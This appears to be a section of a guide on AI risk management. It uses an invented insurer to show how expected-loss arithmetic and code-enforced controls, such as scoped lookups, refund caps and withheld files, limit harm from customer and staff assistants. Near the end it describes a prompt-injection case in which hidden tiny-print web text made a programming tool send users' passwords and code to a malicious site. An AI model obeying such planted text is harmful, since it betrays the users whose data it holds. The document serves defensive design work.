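The customer assistant has all three Rule of Two properties because it reads claims emails, opens accounts and pays refunds. The staff assistant has A and B, because outsiders wrote many of the letters in the claim files, but it lacks C as long as the insurer blocks every automatic route out. The insurer cannot have a person approve all 200,000 of the customer assistant's replies a year, so it has to narrow the properties with ordinary code. The look-up tool can fetch only the logged-in customer's rows, replies can go only to the address on file, and refunds can go only to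 that customer, up to a cap. Neither rule determines how low the cap should be or whether a control is worth its price.

### The insurer's decision

The insurer starts with what could go wrong for each property and each assistant.

| Property and tool | Possible attacker | Worst outcome | Can the insurer undo it? | Is a guarantee available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, customer assistant | Anyone who can email a claim | A violent man learns his former partner's address | No | Yes, in the look-up tool |
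| Records, staff assistant | A curious employee, or the writer of a letter on file | The same, if he works there | No | Yes, by checking permissions before each search |
| Refunds, customer assistant | A claimant or a garage | Many fraudsters copy one successful email | Partly | Yes for the cap, no for whether a claim is honest |
| Refunds, staff assistant | None | None | Not needed | Yes, because it has no refund tool |
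| Confidentiality, customer assistant | A claimant in a dispute | He reads the insurer's legal advice on his case | No | Only by withholding the documents |
| Confidentiality, staff assistant | Usually none | A manager learns of an employee's illness | No | Only by withholding the documents |
| Accuracy, customer assistant | Usually none | A customer pays for repairs that the policy excludes | Yes, by paying him | No |
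| Accuracy, staff assistant | Usually none | Handlers reject hundreds of valid claims | Yes, if somebody notices | No |

The next table shows the expected financial loss from these failures, using only invented figures. The expected loss is the number of cases, times the failure rate with mitigations alone, times the average loss from one failure.

| Property and tool | Cases a year | Failure rate | Average loss | Expected loss a year | At ten times the rate | Stronger control | Cost a year |
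|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, customer | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £400 | £8,000 | £80,000 | Identity check in the look-up tool | £20,000 |
| Records, staff | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | £300 | £3,000 | £30,000 | Permission check before search | £5,000 |
| Refunds over £200, customer | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | £900 | £9,000 | £90,000 | Cap in the refund tool | £2,000 |
| Refunds up to £200, customer | 18,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £150 | £2,700 | £27,000 | A person checks every refund | £18,000 |
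| Confidentiality, customer | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £2,000 | £40,000 | £400,000 | Withhold internal notes | £25,000 |
| Confidentiality, staff | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £320 | £16,000 | £160,000 | Withhold medical and personnel files | £10,000 |
| Accuracy, customer | 30,000 | 1 in 200 | £300 | £45,000 | £450,000 | A person answers questions about cover | £180,000 |
| Accuracy, staff | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | £150 | £7,500 | £75,000 | The tool shows the clause and gives no answer | £30,000 |

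The insurer needs a rule for comparing the last column with the losses. Suppose that when its own money is at risk, it buys a control only if the control costs less than the loss it prevents. When other people would bear the harm, it pays up to three times the loss, a factor borrowed from HSE's rule of thumb.

For records, the look-up check costs 2.5 times the expected loss, which is within the insurer's limit, so the insurer buys it. The staff permission check costs 1.7 times the expected loss and passes more easily. If the insurer simply compared costs with benefits, both checks would fail at the stated rates but pass if the rates were ten times worse.

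The insurer has better reasons than this arithmetic to buy the look-up check. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests, and even those would only show how the tool handles ordinary emails, not a fraudster's. Once a fraudster has learned an address, the disclosure can't be undone.

The refund cap costs £2,000 and prevents £9,000 of losses, so it is worth having at any plausible failure rate. Having a person check all 18,000 smaller refunds would cost £18,000 and prevent at most £2,700 of losses, so it would not be worthwhile. If the failure rate were ten times as high, the checks would prevent up to £27,000 of losses, and the insurer should pay for them.

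The insurer also has to allow for a fraudulent email spreading on a forum. If it normally pays about £5,000 a day in small refunds, it could have the refund tool stop at £8,000 a day until somebody investigates. If the fraud went unnoticed for two days, the insurer would lose at most £16,000, whatever the model does. The staff assistant doesn't need this limit unless somebody connects it to the payment system.

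**Confidentiality.** The customer assistant does not need to read the insurer's legal advice or notes on suspected fraud. Withholding them guarantees that it cannot disclose them. This costs £25,000 a year, because handlers must answer some emails that the assistant could have answered, but it prevents an expected loss of £40,000.

The staff assistant's average loss of £320 per failure assumes that 99 failures in 100 cost £20 of somebody's time and the other, which reveals an illness, costs £30,000. Removing the medical and personnel files from the search would do the insurer more good than buying a better classifier. Even if the failure rate stayed the same, the expected loss would fall from £16,000 to about £1,000. The files would also stay out of reach if the classifier were ten times worse than its tests suggested.

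**Accuracy.** An organisation cannot guarantee that a model's answers are accurate, so the alternative to accepting some errors is to let the model do less. Suppose one in ten of the customer assistant's 150 wrong answers a year about cover leads a customer to spend £3,000 that the policy will not repay. The annual loss is then £45,000. Having people answer all 30,000 questions would cost four times as much, so the insurer keeps the assistant and tests it. If the assistant were wrong ten times as often, the loss would be £450,000, and people should answer instead.

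The staff assistant's figures assume that handlers catch half of its 50 wrong answers and that each of the other 25 costs a claimant £300. The insurer again keeps the model at the stated error rate, but would switch to a plain search if the rate were ten times as high. Both comparisons make the alternatives look better than they are, because they leave out the mistakes people make when reading policies themselves.

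The decision changes long before the error rate is ten times worse. With the factor of three, the break-even rate for either assistant is about 1 in 150. A test of 3,000 questions would produce about 15 errors at a true rate of 1 in 200 and about 20 at 1 in 150, too small a difference to distinguish the two rates reliably. The insurer should treat the decision as close, show customers the policy clause beside each answer, and count the complaints.

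The five controls that the insurer buys at the stated rates cost £62,000 a year in total and cut the expected loss from about £131,000 to about £56,000. Wrong answers make up 93% of the remaining loss, so the insurer should spend most of its testing budget on accuracy, even though disclosures and fraud are more likely to worry the board.

### A job for an ordinary form

A fifth property shows when to leave the language model out. The insurer wants to pay claims only into bank accounts that the customer has confirmed, because fraudsters often impersonate customers and ask companies to change the account details.

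Suppose 4,000 customers a year ask for such a change, the average payment is £2,500, and an assistant that handles the requests by email accepts one false request for every 1,000 it receives. The insurer would lose £10,000 a year, or £100,000 if the rate were ten times as high. The insurer could instead reply to every request with a link to a form behind the customer's login, and confirm the change by text message to the number already on file. The form might cost £3,000 a year.

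A customer changing bank details has to supply a name, a sort code and an account number. A form can collect these without a language model, which would add a way to fail and almost no benefit. The NCSC's advice about systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk supports the same conclusion, but the insurer could reach it without that advice. Neither assistant should have a tool that can change the account details. A thief who has both the customer's password and phone could still change them through the form.

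### When to reopen the decision

An approval covers only the system that the director signed for, and it is difficult to define which later changes matter. In a draft guide to authorisation that it consulted on in 2009, NIST called a change significant if it could affect a system's security. Philpott (2009), in *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F*, objected that this covered almost anything anyone does on a computer and could discourage improvements. The EU's phrase "significant changes" leaves a similar question open, and gives a company some reason to keep using an old design.

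The insurer can avoid the argument by listing its triggers in advance:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The staff assistant starts to search employees' inboxes | Who can write text that the model reads, and the worst thing it could disclose |
| New tool | The staff assistant gains the ability to send email | Every guarantee that assumed no route out |
| Wider audience | Garages and brokers can log in to the staff assistant | Permissions, accountability and who might attack |
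| Stronger model | The supplier replaces the model overnight | Every measured failure rate |

The look-up check and the refund cap still work when the insurer switches to a new model, because ordinary code enforces both whatever the model writes. However, the earlier test results for accuracy and resistance to injection no longer apply. Newer models are usually better at both, but not always, as GPT-5.5 showed. A more capable model may also make better use of a badly designed tool, so the insurer should repeat its attack tests as well as its accuracy tests.

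Adding tools or data sources can break a guarantee even when the code that enforces it stays the same. Google's programming tool Antigravity could read web pages and browse on its user's behalf. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print on a web page, which made the tool collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them to a malicious site. A programming tool limited to the user's own files could not have read that page or sent data to the site.

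Growth should also be on the list. If the number of emails rises tenfold and the failure rate stays the same, the expected loss rises tenfold too. The cost of having people answer would also rise, so the comparison for accuracy might not change, but a fixed-price control that was too expensive last year may now cost less than the losses it would prevent.

### Commercial pressure and liability

The calculation above counts everybody's losses. A company under pressure may count only its own, and the result can be quite different. Suppose only one in ten customers misled about their cover recovers their money from the insurer. At the ten-times failure rate, the customers lose £450,000 but the insurer pays only £45,000. Having people answer would cost the insurer £180,000, so it would save money by leaving the failing assistant in place.

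Liability corrects this only to the extent that people bring claims. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website. The insurer's customers could cite the ruling in a similar dispute, though it would not bind a court elsewhere. But few people will bring a case over a sum that small, and one such award would not pay for much testing.

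Commercial pressure also affects which defences companies prefer. Meta's programming agent avoids human approval because its developers want to work at scale, so they filter its inputs instead. This is reasonable if the filter works. Suppliers of detection products have a reason to overstate how well filtering works, and Willison is deeply suspicious of their claims to catch "95% of attacks". He also observes that when researchers reported data theft through AI products, the companies usually fixed it promptly by blocking the route through which the data left. Those companies chose a deterministic defence once the flaw was public, which suggests that many could have adopted one earlier.

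Researchers can exert this pressure only if companies accept their reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classified 46 vendors as proactive in explaining how they treat AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The study also compared these policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic publications, and found that rewards for reporting flaws had lagged behind both. These figures describe written policies, so a silent vendor may still fix the flaws people report to it.

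Regulators are under pressure too. The EU's legislators said they had delayed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late and the compliance burden was heavier than expected. Companies gained 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, and 12 months for AI in products that have their own safety rules. During that time, Article 9 does not require anyone to judge a residual risk.

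The insurer has the most influence over its supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask for notice before the model changes, a deadline for fixing critical flaws, a published address for reporting flaws, and payment if the supplier misses the deadline. A small insurer may get none of these from a large software company. In that case, its own code has to enforce the guarantees it cares about most, because the supplier may change the model without notice.
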